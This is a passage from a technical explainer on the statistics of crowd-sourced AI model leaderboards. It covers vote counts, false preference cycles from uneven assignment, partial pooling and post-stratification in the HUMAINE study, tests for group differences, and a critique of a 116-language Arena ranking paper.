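| 53% | 0.06 | 2,200 | 2,900 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 200 | 260 |

Halving the margin between two models quadruples the number of votes needed to confirm which one is ahead. Confirming the 51% to 49% lead at the top of Arena's November 2026 text ranking would take almost 20,000 votes between the top two models, several times as many as the leader had against all its opponents combined.

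Detecting a 53% win rate for one pair of models in one group takes about 2,200 decisive votes, meaning votes that pick a winner. If a quarter of voters choose a tie, the designer needs about 2,900 votes to get that many. A study of five models has ten pairs, so detecting a 53% win rate for every pair in each of three groups takes about 65,000 decisive votes. Detecting a 3-point difference between two groups' win rates takes about 4,400 decisive votes from each group for every pair.

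PRISM was small by this standard. A sample of 100 participants supplied about 14 comparisons per pair of models, enough to detect a win rate of roughly 87%. All 1,246 people in the ranking data supplied 168 per pair, enough to detect about 61%. Even that is optimistic, because the six comparisons from one set of four ratings aren't independent. The overall ranking is more precise than the result for any single pair, since each model's score uses its results against all 20 others. But that doesn't help establish whether C really beats A, which anyone looking for a cycle needs to know.

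Lee recommends estimating the lead from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, then using the formula to calculate how many votes are needed. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies about 730 votes for 90% power. But the 95% confidence interval around that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the true lead could be much larger or smaller, or the other model could be ahead. A pilot this small is useful for spotting when one model is far ahead. Otherwise, it's safer to base the calculation on the smallest lead that would change the decision.

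Lee also suggests using a fixed set of carefully chosen prompts if the budget is too small, because win rates varied more from prompt to prompt in Arena's data than on MT-Bench, a benchmark with such a set. But leads were no larger on MT-Bench, where the median winner took 78.5% of the votes, compared with 82.1% in Arena. The comparison covered only 15 pairs of models on MT-Bench and 34 in Arena, so it's weak evidence for or against fixed prompts. Fixing the prompts also changes what the ranking measures.

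*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to predict votes on many extra prompts and human votes to correct the judge's average error. This reduced costs by up to 53% in simulations. But all three judges that Jha tested agreed more often with crowd workers than with experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. A correction based on everyone's votes could therefore leave errors in both groups' results, so each group still needs its own human votes.

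### How many votes each person casts

Recruiting one person for 20 votes is usually cheaper than recruiting 20 people. But if someone votes repeatedly on the same two models, the later votes add less information, because a person who dislikes one model's style will keep voting against it. If each person votes k times on a pair, and the correlation between votes by the same person is ρ, the number of votes needed rises by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With ten votes each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the number needed rises from 2,200 to about 4,100, cast by about 410 people.

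Lee found almost no effect of this kind among Arena votes that share a prompt. But few Arena prompts recur, and the result doesn't cover votes that share a voter. The simplest precaution is to spread each person's votes over different pairs of models. Limiting the number of votes per person also helps, because otherwise someone who votes 200 times counts as much as 200 people who vote once.

Collecting several votes per person also shows which preferences go together, which can reveal factions that no survey question covered. A simulated run in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) used a median of 24 comparisons per user. The median PRISM participant rated 19 sets of answers, and the median for Community Alignment, the dataset Zhang and colleagues released, is 67.

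### Which pairs to show

A Bradley-Terry fit needs only enough pairs to link all the models, directly or through others. A designer could therefore compare each new model only with A. That saves votes, but without comparisons between B and C, nobody can detect a cycle among A, B and C. With a limited budget, a sensible compromise is to compare every pair among the models that might come first and use fewer pairs for the weaker models.

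Many platforms change which models they pair as votes come in. They may show close rivals or new models more often to rank them quickly. Arena normally gives each public model a similar chance of appearing, with some adjustments, and has said that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. An April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also mentioned showing new models more often.

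Comparing some pairs of models more often than others can change a Bradley-Terry ranking even when the voters stay the same, as the earlier example with a doubled pair showed. Sargent and colleagues explain that collecting more votes does not fix this. Like Arena, they correct for it with inverse weighting, which works only if the platform records each pair's probability of being chosen at the time of the vote and never lets it fall to zero. They also prove that a platform must keep choosing some comparisons at random unless its AI judge is perfect.

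### How uneven assignment creates a false cycle

The next problem is who votes on each pair. Suppose two equally large groups have opposite preferences. One ranks the models A, B, C, the other ranks them C, B, A, and everyone votes accordingly. If both groups vote equally often on every pair, all three pairs are tied at 50%. Now suppose the votes arrive like this:

| Pair | Votes from the A, B, C group | Votes from the C, B, A group | Result |
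|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 800 | 200 | A wins 80% |
| B against C | 800 | 200 | B wins 80% |
| C against A | 400 | 1,600 | C wins 80% |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | |

The result is a majority cycle with large margins, even though the population has no majority preference. More votes in the same pattern would only make the cycle look more certain. Checking the overall mix of voters wouldn't reveal the problem, because each group cast exactly half of the votes.

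In this case, the win rates add up to 240%, which is a warning sign because the total can't exceed 200% if voters are consistent and the same mix of people judges every pair. But with splits of 60% to 40% instead of 80% to 20%, the same false cycle appears and the total is only 180%. Because the fair result is a tie, even splits of 51% to 49% would produce the false cycle.

Weighting the pairs equally, as Arena does, doesn't remove this cycle. The 2,000 votes between C and A would count as 1,000, but C would still win 80% of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena, points out that Bradley-Terry assumes an unbiased sample of comparisons. Here, the sample for each pair is biased in favour of one group.

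Such an imbalance could arise by accident. For example, a platform might launch model C in a week when many new users arrive from one country, and show C more often that week. If the platform draws pairs at random, each country's users should see the same mix of pairs on any given day, but the mix of users can change from week to week. Votes from ordinary chats, which Arena has included since May 2026, may be more prone to this imbalance because those users first choose which model to chat with.

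The best remedy is to randomise the pairs within each group, using the same probabilities for every group. Where possible, the platform should draw the pair after the user writes the prompt, so that prompt types are balanced too. Random draws still leave small differences, which can change which model wins the majority when the population is evenly divided. A paid study can avoid this by setting quotas, such as 500 votes from each group on every pair, and shuffling the order in which people see the pairs.

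If the analyst has already collected the votes, they can reweight them so that every pair has the same group mix. A vote's weight is its group's target share divided by that group's actual share of the votes on that pair. For A against B, a vote from the first group gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and one from the second gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each model then has a weighted total of 500 votes, so the pair is tied again. Reweighting also ties the other two pairs, which removes the cycle.

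Reweighting reduces the precision of those 1,000 votes to that of about 640 equally weighted ones. It can't make up for a group that cast no votes on a pair, and it corrects only for groups the analyst knows about. If the real division is between programmers and novelists, weighting by age may leave the false cycle in place. Randomisation also balances groups that nobody thought to record, so it's the better choice when the designer can still use it.

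### Whether to record who voted

This reweighting requires group labels. LMArena told its users that the votes it shares are anonymous and never linked to them. Khalaf and colleagues, who used a public release of about 136,000 votes, could therefore group voters only by the language of their prompts. Language is a poor substitute for country or age, since an English prompt could come from almost anywhere.

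Publishing only combined scores loses even more information. Jha wanted to include HelpSteer2, another set of human ratings, but couldn't because its published scores don't identify the annotators. PRISM identifies annotators by pseudonym, but Jha couldn't use it either because only one person took part in each conversation, so no two people judged the same answers. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare groups on identical answers.

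The argument for anonymity is strong when people discuss their health, religion or politics. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' IDs with pseudonyms, checked the data for personal information and prohibited users of the data from trying to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that some privacy risk remains. A ranking needs much less data than PRISM collected. A platform can make the corrections described here using a random code for each voter, a few broad categories such as age band and country, the date, and the probability of showing that pair of models, and it can keep the text of the conversations private.

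## Estimating a ranking for each group

When votes are labelled by group, an analyst can estimate group rankings in three ways. A separate fit uses only the group's votes. A pooled fit uses everyone's votes and gives every group the same ranking. Partial pooling estimates a result for each group but pulls it towards the overall result, more strongly where the group has few votes. The groups can be based on demographics or on something else the platform records, such as the language of the prompts on Arena.

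### How partial pooling works

Suppose model A wins 57% of all votes against model B, but only 10 of the 25 votes from one small group. Fitting that group's votes separately gives an estimated win rate for A of 40% in the group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 59%. Fitting all the votes together gives an estimate of 57% for the same group.

The better guess depends on how much groups really differ. If most groups are within a few points of the overall win rate, the small group's 40% is probably mostly bad luck. The analyst can estimate the real differences by comparing the spread of the groups' results with the spread that chance alone would produce. Let τ be the standard deviation of the groups' true win rates. The partially pooled estimate is then approximately

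estimate = w × group win rate + (1 − w) × overall win rate, where w = n/(n + 0.25/τ²)

Here n is the group's number of votes, and 0.25 is roughly the variance of a single vote. If τ is 5 percentage points, 0.25/0.05² is 100, so a group with 100 votes ends up halfway between its own result and the overall one. For a group that gives A 40% of its votes, the estimates are:

| Votes in the group | Separate fit (95% interval) | Weight on the group's own votes | Partially pooled estimate |
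|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% (21–59%) | 0.20 | 53.6% |
| 100 | 40% (30–50%) | 0.50 | 48.5% |
| 400 | 40% (35–45%) | 0.80 | 43.4% |
| 2,500 | 40% (38–42%) | 0.96 | 40.7% |

With 25 votes and a τ of 5 points, partial pooling changes the group's preferred model from B to A. If τ were 10 points, the group's estimate would be 48.5%, and B would still be ahead. If the groups' results varied no more than chance would explain, τ would be zero and every group would get the pooled result.

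Partial pooling is more accurate on average, but not for every group. With 25 votes from a group, it cuts the typical error from 10 percentage points to about 4.5 if the group's true win rate is 52%, but raises it from 10 to 14 if the true win rate is 40%. The estimates are therefore least accurate for small groups with unusual tastes, which may be the ones the analyst most wants to find. The only real fix is to collect more votes from them.

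With many AI models, the same idea works on scores instead of win rates. Each group has its own adjustment to each model's score, and partial pooling pulls these adjustments towards zero. An analyst can also treat each person as a group. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of mental healthcare questions annotated by clinicians, adds parameters for individual annotators to a Bradley-Terry model to reduce overfitting. A model overfits when it follows chance patterns in a small number of votes.

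With an estimate for each group, the analyst can reweight the groups to match their shares of a target population, a method called post-stratification. In the earlier example with two age groups, this changes A's pooled 57% to 47% for a population with 30% of its people in the younger group.

Survey researchers often combine partial pooling with post-stratification, which they call multilevel regression with post-stratification. *PoSSUM* (2025) uses this method to estimate how Americans would vote in 2024 from a language model's judgments about social media users. Partial pooling is also meant to counter stereotyping by the language model, which can exaggerate the link between a person's traits and their vote.

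### HUMAINE

HUMAINE, a study that became a running leaderboard, applies both methods to AI models. Nora Petrova, Andrew Gordon and Enzo Blindow described it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All three work at Prolific, the company that PRISM also used to recruit participants. Prolific sells access to participants, and Sinha (2025), in *Product Updates*, describes leading AI labs using its experts to evaluate their models, so the company stands to gain if people distrust rankings from self-selected voters like Arena's. However, HUMAINE's votes are public, so other researchers can refit its ranking.

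The study covered 28 AI models and had 23,404 participants in the US and UK, who earned £9 an hour. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. They had to complete at least three turns before voting, and the median was six. Using the same messages keeps the comparison controlled, but a follow-up question may suit one model's previous answer better than the other's.

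Participants then chose a winner or a tie on task performance, communication style, conversation flow, trust and safety, and overall preference. The first four criteria came from a pilot in which 514 people rated models on 30 aspects. Many of the ratings were correlated, so the researchers combined the aspects into four. During the main study, a language model warned people who wrote low-effort messages, and the researchers removed anyone with three warnings, who made up less than 1.6% of the sample.

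The 22 groups consist of three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Prolific's *HUMAINE* reports a recruitment target of about 1,000 people per group. The groups overlap, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them and could take part once for each. Within each group, an algorithm chose which models to compare, favouring pairs whose outcome was most uncertain.

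### The statistical model, term by term

HUMAINE extends Bradley-Terry with terms for ties and for the voter's traits. For a vote between A and B, it first calculates A's advantage:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

The base score θ describes how well an AI model does apart from group effects. The term u_A is the sum of three adjustments to A's score, for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the sum on the same scale as a single adjustment. If a trait is missing, its adjustment is zero.

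The advantage then gives the chance of each outcome:

P(A wins) = e^η/Z, P(tie) = ν/Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η)/Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

The tie parameter ν differs between the five questions. For two equally good models, the chance of a tie is ν/(2 + ν), so a ν of 0.22 gives 10% ties and a ν of 3.7 gives 65%. Without ties, the formula is Bradley-Terry with a score gap of 2η.

Suppose A's base score is 0.10 higher than B's, and ν is 0.25. One voter's age adds 0.20 to A's lead, their ethnicity subtracts 0.04 and their politics adds 0.10. These add up to 0.26, so η = 0.10 + 0.26/√3 = 0.25. This voter has a 55.5% chance of choosing A, a 33.7% chance of choosing B and a 10.8% chance of choosing a tie. For an otherwise identical voter whose age subtracts 0.20, the chances are 45.3% for A and 43.6% for B.

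Partial pooling applies to the adjustments. For each question, each trait has its own τ, shared by all AI models, which sets how large the adjustments tend to be. If votes follow a consistent age pattern, the τ for age grows and lets the age adjustments grow too. If there's no clear pattern, the adjustments shrink towards zero.

The researchers also assumed in advance that τ is probably small, with an average of 1/12 and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.25. At 0.25, a typical adjustment would move a model from 50% of the decisive votes to about 57%. This assumption keeps the groups' estimates close together when there are few votes, but enough votes can override it. The method is therefore more likely to understate real disagreement than to report disagreement that doesn't exist.

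The last step is post-stratification, in which HUMAINE averages the adjustments for each trait, weighted by population shares, and adds the result to each model's base score. The weighting matters most for ethnicity, because the study recruited similar numbers from groups of very different sizes. Suppose A's adjustment relative to B is −0.12 for white voters and +0.04 for each of three other ethnic groups. The unweighted average of the four is zero. If white people are 64% of the population and the other groups 12% each, the weighted average is −0.062. After being divided by √3, this adjustment reduces A's lead from 0.10 to 0.064, and its expected share of the points (counting a tie as half) from 54.4% to 52.8%.

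*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes all these weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about party support. The political weights must come from another source, which the paper doesn't name. People over 55 on Prolific may also be more comfortable with technology than others their age, and none of the weights correct for that. The researchers suggest also weighting by gender, education and socioeconomic status in future.

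### What HUMAINE found

HUMAINE's final score is the expected number of points an AI model would earn if it were compared once with every other model, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model, assuming the statistical model is right. deepseek-chat-v3-0324 ranked second. Mistral's Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3 came next, with overlapping uncertainty intervals, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to order confidently.

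Age divided the voters most. On average, an AI model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium is the clearest example:

| Voters | Magistral Medium's rank in the US | In the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 1st | 2nd |
| Aged 55 and over | 5th | 10th |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better as voters' age increased and ranked first among older voters in both countries. As in PRISM, the groups may have discussed different topics, which could explain some of these differences.

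The ranking also changed with the question. Grok 3 was second for task performance but eighth for communication style. Magistral Medium was second for the flow of the conversation but twelfth for trust and safety. One passage in the paper ranks Gemini first on every question, but another ranks the DeepSeek model first for communication style.

On trust and safety, 65% of votes were ties, compared with only 10% on overall preference. The models may have been similarly safe, or ordinary conversations about topics like cooking or sport may have given people little to judge. Either way, the trust ranking is based on much less information. The study collected about 24,000 votes on each question, so only about 8,400 votes on trust and safety were decisive, or about 22 for each pair of models.

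People aged 55 and over chose ties in 12.5% of votes on the overall question, compared with 9.7% for those under 35. The gap was wider on task performance, at 39% and 32%. HUMAINE's statistical model has no term for this difference, because all groups share the same tie parameter on each question.

### The leaderboard in 2026

HUMAINE has kept adding models. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes collected up to June 2026. By then Gemini 2.5 Pro had fallen to fifth, behind three newer Google models and Claude Fable 5. The flagship Qwen model and the DeepSeek models ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while the Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK.

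Prolific also found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how people judge. It argues that both findings can be true, because a small average difference between groups can move a model several places when the models ranked near it are almost equally good. For example, suppose one group chooses model A over model B 55% of the time, and an equally large group does so 45% of the time. Knowing a voter's group then explains just 1% of the variation in votes. Yet A beats B in the first group and loses to it in the second, and A's Elo rating relative to B is about 70 points higher in the first group.

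However, the 1% comes from measures such as how much people write in their comments, not from which model they prefer, so it is weak evidence for Prolific's broader claim that demographics "barely move what people prefer". Prolific thinks styles of judgement matter more, such as whether someone decides based on one quality or finds one model better at everything. In the most common matchups, a model's win share differed by 25 to 40 points between such styles. But Prolific works out the style from the same ratings as the vote, so a designer couldn't use it to recruit voters, and part of the difference may be circular.

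In July 2026, the HUMAINE leaderboard had 54 models. Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, reports that Google still held the top three places, and that OpenAI's new models Terra, Luna and Sol entered at 27th, 36th and 38th. Each new model had about 1,100 comparisons, which Bhatia considers enough to place it in a tier but not to determine its exact rank.

Results for groups are much less certain. Each comparison counts towards one age group, one ethnic group and one political group, so 1,100 comparisons give each group an average of 150. Bhatia mentions early signs that Americans aged 18 to 34 rank Terra above GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, but warns that the error bars are wide. With so few votes, partial pooling will also have pulled this group's ranking towards everyone else's.

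### How much of a group's ranking comes from its own votes

The original study had the same problem in milder form. It reports between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group. With 28 models there are 378 pairs, so each group supplied an average of five to seven votes per pair. If a pair has five votes, even a 5–0 result isn't significant at the 5% level, and if it has seven, only a 7–0 result is. (These counts may be generous. Across the 22 groups they add up to at least 40,656, far more than the study's 24,000 or so comparisons, so they must include some comparisons more than once.)

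Votes are even sparser for lopsided matchups, because the algorithm chose close ones more often. These votes alone are too few to establish that a given group prefers one particular model to another, unless the preference is overwhelming.

As with PRISM, the ranking is more precise than the result for any single pair. Each model had 132 to 188 votes per group, so fitting each group separately would give a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points on a model's average win rate, or 50 to 60 Elo points. Partial pooling narrows this margin by using data from the other groups. Both gains in precision assume that one score per model describes the group's preferences and that the groups are broadly alike.

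HUMAINE also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. Suppose that young Democrats and older Republicans choose A 60% of the time, while young Republicans and older Democrats choose B 60% of the time. If the four combinations are equally common, young people as a whole split evenly, and so do older people, Democrats and Republicans. An additive model would find no differences between these groups and would miss the disagreement among the four combinations, which statisticians call an interaction between age and politics.

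The researchers looked for interactions only in how often people chose a tie. In the US, interactions explained 7% of the variation in tie rates across combinations of age and politics, and 41% across combinations of age and ethnicity. The US effects were small, at 2 percentage points or less. The largest UK effect was 8.5 points, but some UK combinations had very little data. For example, Black supporters of Reform UK provided only 26 observations.

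Tie rates are a poor test of the assumption, because young Democrats and young Republicans could choose ties equally often and still prefer opposite models. The researchers left out interactions partly to keep the results easy to interpret and partly because combinations of all three traits had a median of only 105 observations. Such small samples are a good reason not to fit every combination separately, but partial pooling could still handle combinations of two traits, which had a median of 400 to 650 observations. The researchers suggest trying this in future.

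Running a separate tournament for each group can also give each pair of models a different mix of voters, the same kind of imbalance that caused the false cycle described earlier. HUMAINE's adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics correct for much of this imbalance, but only to the extent that they accurately describe the groups' preferences. Pairing models at random would have avoided the imbalance but used more votes on lopsided matchups.

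### Averaging scores or averaging win rates

HUMAINE averages the scores across groups and then calculates win rates from the averages, which always produces a ranking. Calculating win rates for each group first and then averaging them can produce a cycle.

The two methods can disagree even when they start from the same group scores. Suppose the A-first, B-first and C-first groups have 40%, 35% and 25% of voters, and each group's Bradley-Terry scores are 4, 2 and 0 from its favourite model to its least favourite. A's average score is 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.1, B's is 2.2 and C's is 1.7.

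| Pair | Average of the groups' win rates | Win rate from the averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 57.9% | 47.5% |
| B against C | 66.5% | 62.2% |
| C against A | 53.6% | 40.1% |

As before, the averaged win rates form a cycle, but the averaged scores give the ranking B, A, C. This ranking puts B above A even though A would win almost 58% of the votes between them.

Averaged win rates, rather than averaged scores, predict a vote because they estimate how often people in the population would choose A over B. Averaged scores give extra weight to groups with one-sided votes. For instance, a group that chooses A over B 99.9% of the time has 1.8 times as much influence on the averaged scores as an equally large group that chooses A 98% of the time, but only 4% more influence on the averaged win rates.

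Analysts who want strong preferences to count for more can't assume that a large score gap shows a strong preference. A group's votes can also be one-sided because its members share the same mild preference. Large gaps are also hard to estimate, because they depend on the few votes for the less popular model.

The two methods probably disagree little in HUMAINE's case, because its win rates are mostly moderate. For example, Claude Fable 5, near the top of the July 2026 leaderboard, beat 27th-placed Terra in only six matchups out of ten. In that range the Bradley-Terry curve is almost straight, so averaging before or after applying it makes little difference. In the three-group example, the two methods agree when each group chooses the better-liked of two neighbouring models less than 64% of the time. Nearly tied models could still change places, and these are common in the middle of the leaderboard.

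Averaging scores also requires less population data than averaging win rates. Because HUMAINE adds together its adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, averaging its scores requires only the population share of each age band, ethnic group and political group. Averaging win rates requires the share of every combination, such as Hispanic Democrats aged 18 to 34 (36 combinations in the US and 60 in the UK). An analyst who has those shares can calculate both averages from the same fit, and should distrust a ranking by average score that puts B above A when the averaged win rates favour A.

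Even the averaged win rates can fail to show a cycle among voters who share an age band, ethnicity and politics, because the fit gives them all the same scores. The analyst has to check the votes themselves to find one.

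## Testing whether differences between groups are real

Rankings fitted to few votes will differ between groups even if the groups have identical preferences. Before reporting that Polish and English speakers prefer different models, an analyst has to rule out chance. The analyst can then check whether the difference comes from people's tastes or from something else, such as what they asked about.

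### Why small groups seem to disagree

Suppose that in every group, 55% of votes favour model A over model B in the long run. No group truly disagrees with another, but some will give B more votes by luck:

| Votes per group | Chance that a given group favours B | Chance that at least one of ten groups does |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 97% |
| 99 | 16% | 82% |
| 399 | 2% | 20% |
| 999 | 0.07% | 0.7% |

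If each group casts 25 votes, about three groups in ten will appear to prefer B. An analyst can easily mistake this for a pattern, especially when looking at many pairs and reporting the ones with the most disagreement. For example, Khalaf and colleagues listed the five pairs of models, out of 253, for which votes differed most between Arena's four largest prompt languages, but those results are based on only 5 to 30 votes in each language other than English.

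### Predicting held-out votes

The most useful check is to set some votes aside, fit a pooled ranking and a separate ranking for each group to the rest, and see which better predicts each group's held-out votes. If a group's preferences really are different, its own ranking should predict those votes better than the pooled one.

The usual measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a ranking assigned to the voter's actual choice. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. Assigning each model a 50% chance gives a loss of 0.69 whichever wins, but assigning the eventual winner only a 5% chance gives a loss of 3.0.

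The earlier example of a small group shows why the test needs new votes. Model A won 57% of all votes but only 10 of that group's 25. Suppose this was bad luck and the group's true rate is also 57%. A separate fit to the group's votes predicts that A wins 40% of the time. On the original 25 votes, this fit looks better than the pooled fit because its log loss per vote is 0.058 lower. On new votes from the same group, its log loss per vote is 0.059 higher than the pooled fit's.

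Accounting for a real difference between groups improves predictions only slightly. If a group's true win rate is 62% and the pooled fit predicts 57%, even a perfect group ranking lowers log loss by only 0.005 per vote. Detecting that gain with 80% power takes about 3,000 held-out votes. Cross-validation helps because it uses every vote as a test once. The analyst divides the votes into five parts and predicts each part from the other four. A partially pooled fit is also worth including, because noise can make a separate fit predict worse than the pooled fit even if the group does differ.

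Bakshi, Bose and colleagues ran three versions of this check on Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026). They held out a random fifth of the votes, then a fifth of the model pairs, then the most recent votes. Flexible statistical models, including one that can represent cycles, lowered log loss by at most 0.0002 per vote, from about 1.05, and did worse than Bradley-Terry on held-out pairs. Adding six parameters for how closely two AI models are related, such as whether they are versions of the same model, lowered log loss by about 0.001 on random votes from 2024. Like these relationships, language is outside information, so it might also help, but Bakshi and colleagues didn't test it.

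Votes from one person, or on one prompt, should all go on the same side of the split between fitting and test data. Otherwise, a ranking can score well because it was fitted to other votes from the same person or on the same prompt. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?" in a public release of Arena votes. Arena's votes are anonymous, so outside researchers can't split them by person, but splitting by date is a rough substitute.

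### Shuffling the group labels

A second check, the permutation test, estimates how much the groups would appear to disagree if group labels were unrelated to preferences. The analyst measures the difference between the groups, then shuffles the group labels at random and measures it again, repeating the shuffle perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the original one.

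In the earlier example with two age groups, A won 70% of 600 votes from younger people and 37.5% of 400 votes from older people, a gap of 32.5 points. Randomly shuffling the age labels would produce a gap of more than 6 points only about 5% of the time, so this gap is clearly not due to chance. But if A had won 14 of 20 votes from younger people and 3 of 8 from older people, the percentages would be the same, and about 20% of shuffles would produce a gap at least as large.

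When shuffling data to test for a difference between groups, the analyst has to keep each person's ratings together. *GRASP* (2023), which presents a method for studying disagreement between groups of raters, explains that common significance tests assume independent ratings, which isn't true when one person gives many. Its method keeps each person's ratings together by shuffling the raters' demographic profiles. If the groups voted on different mixes of pairs, the analyst should also shuffle only within each pair, to avoid mistaking that imbalance for a difference in taste.

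The same approach can test all pairs at once. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) gives a test of whether two groups have the same win rates on every pair, without assuming Bradley-Terry or transitivity. With d models and k votes per pair from each group, the typical difference it can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(kd). It can therefore detect many small differences that testing each pair separately would miss. However, with only one vote per pair from each group, no test without these assumptions works reliably. A significant result also doesn't show which pairs differ or whether anyone's ranking changes.

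### Intervals for differences, and many comparisons

To find out which models' standing differs between groups, the analyst needs an interval for the difference itself, because checking whether the groups' separate intervals overlap can miss a real difference. Suppose A leads B by 40 ± 30 points in one group and trails by 5 ± 30 in another. The two intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, 45 ± 42, excludes zero.

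For ranks, the bootstrap is the simplest method. The analyst resamples the votes within each group with replacement, refits both rankings and records the difference in the model's rank. After repeating this many times, the analyst takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. *RSI Arena* (2026) uses 1,000 resamples for its scores. As with shuffling, it's better to resample people than votes if people voted more than once.

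An average rank change also needs a baseline, because nearly tied models swap places easily. Shuffling the annotators' group labels can provide one by creating random groups of the same sizes. For example, if HUMAINE's age effect is real, it should exceed the average rank change between such random groups.

Testing 20 true null hypotheses at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, so it suits a search across many groups.

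Correcting for multiple tests can change which differences count as significant. Jung and colleagues compared each model's win rate on a topic with its win rate on all other topics, and measured the gap in standard errors. With 53 models and 53 topics, there are 2,809 possible tests, and the Bonferroni correction requires a gap of about 4.3 standard errors. MiniMax-M1's record in maths, 138 wins and 30 losses, passes with a gap of more than 8. With 400 narrower topics, the required gap rises to about 4.7. The model's 95% win rate on algebra still passes, with a gap of 5.4, but its 92% win rate on advanced number theory does not, with a gap of 4.2.

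### A case study with 116 languages

In May 2026, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues argued in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that Arena's single ranking hides strong disagreement between language groups. They used 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, from prompts in 116 languages. They grouped the votes by language, language family, task, and combinations of these, then fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to every group with at least 50 votes. This produced 389 rankings, including the global one.

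Their main claims are that most votes in the pool cancel out, that votes within a language agree much more, and that a small "portfolio" of rankings represents voters far better than a single ranking does. They report that five rankings cover over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. These findings would be important, but the evidence for them is weak.

### What cancelled votes show

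Moondra and colleagues pair each vote with one opposing vote on the same two models, where one is available, and call both votes cancelled. If A beats B by 64 votes to 36, then 72 of the 100 votes cancel. They find that 72.28% of decisive votes cancel, so the leading model in a pair won about 64% of the votes on average.

Votes would cancel even if all voters were alike. If A gives the better answer to 64% of prompts and everyone recognises it, A wins 64% of votes and 72% of them cancel. The same share would cancel if 64% of people always preferred A and the rest always preferred B, so the cancellation figure can't distinguish these cases. Careless voting also adds to the cancellation. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there", and users picked a winner for 79% of them.

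The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its abstract gives the cancelled share as "nearly two-thirds", although 72% is closer to three quarters. The abstract also calls the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable because none would beat another more than 53% of the time. That figure comes from a 50-point gap between first and 50th place on Arena's website, but a 50-point gap on the Elo scale means a 57% win rate. The paper's conversion table uses powers of e where the Elo formula uses powers of 10. For the same reason, the table gives 56% for a 100-point gap, while *RSI Arena*, whose scale follows Arena's, gives 64%.

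A 57% win rate is a small lead, but about 400 votes are enough to detect it. The website lists many more models than the study included. In the paper's global ranking, first and 50th place are 268 points apart, which implies that the first-place model would beat the 50th 82% of the time by the Elo formula, or 66% by the paper's conversion.

### Fifty votes and 52 scores

The smallest groups have fewer votes than there are models to rank. Linking 52 models takes at least 51 votes, so 50 votes can't connect them all. The Bradley-Terry model also has no finite best score for a model that won every vote, because raising its score always improves the fit. Its estimated score then depends on when the software stops or how it limits extreme scores.

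This probably explains the paper's finding that score spreads are about a hundred times larger within languages than in the global ranking, which spans 277 points from first to last. A spread that large would be about 28,000 points, or odds of roughly 10^69 to 1 by the Elo formula, which no group's votes could establish. Moondra and colleagues interpret a wide spread as a sign that voters agree, but in a small group it more likely means there are too few votes.

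They then judge each group's ranking on the same votes they used to fit it. With so few votes, a good fit is almost guaranteed. If every vote is on a different pair and the pairs form no loops, Bradley-Terry scores can match all the votes almost perfectly, even if the voters chose at random.

Individual ranks are just as fragile. Grok 4 is third in the global ranking but last for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic. xAI released the model on 9 July 2025 and the data end on 25 July, so it may have received only a handful of votes in those languages. The paper notes that some groups lack votes linking certain models, and that the fit ranks them against each other anyway. It also notes that one person may have cast many of the votes, so a group of 50 votes could reflect the taste of only a few people.

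### What the random groups control for

The paper compares its language groups with random groups of votes. Scores are more spread out in the language groups, and the combined language and task groups have more predictions close to 0% or 100%. If the random groups were the same size, this would be evidence that language affects preferences, because having too few votes would affect both kinds of group equally.

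However, the paper doesn't give the sizes of the random groups. If they were larger than the language groups, size alone could explain the result, because random groups of 50 votes would also produce enormous spreads. Group size could also explain why grouping by task seemed to make little difference. There are only ten task categories, so most task groups have far more votes than most language groups.

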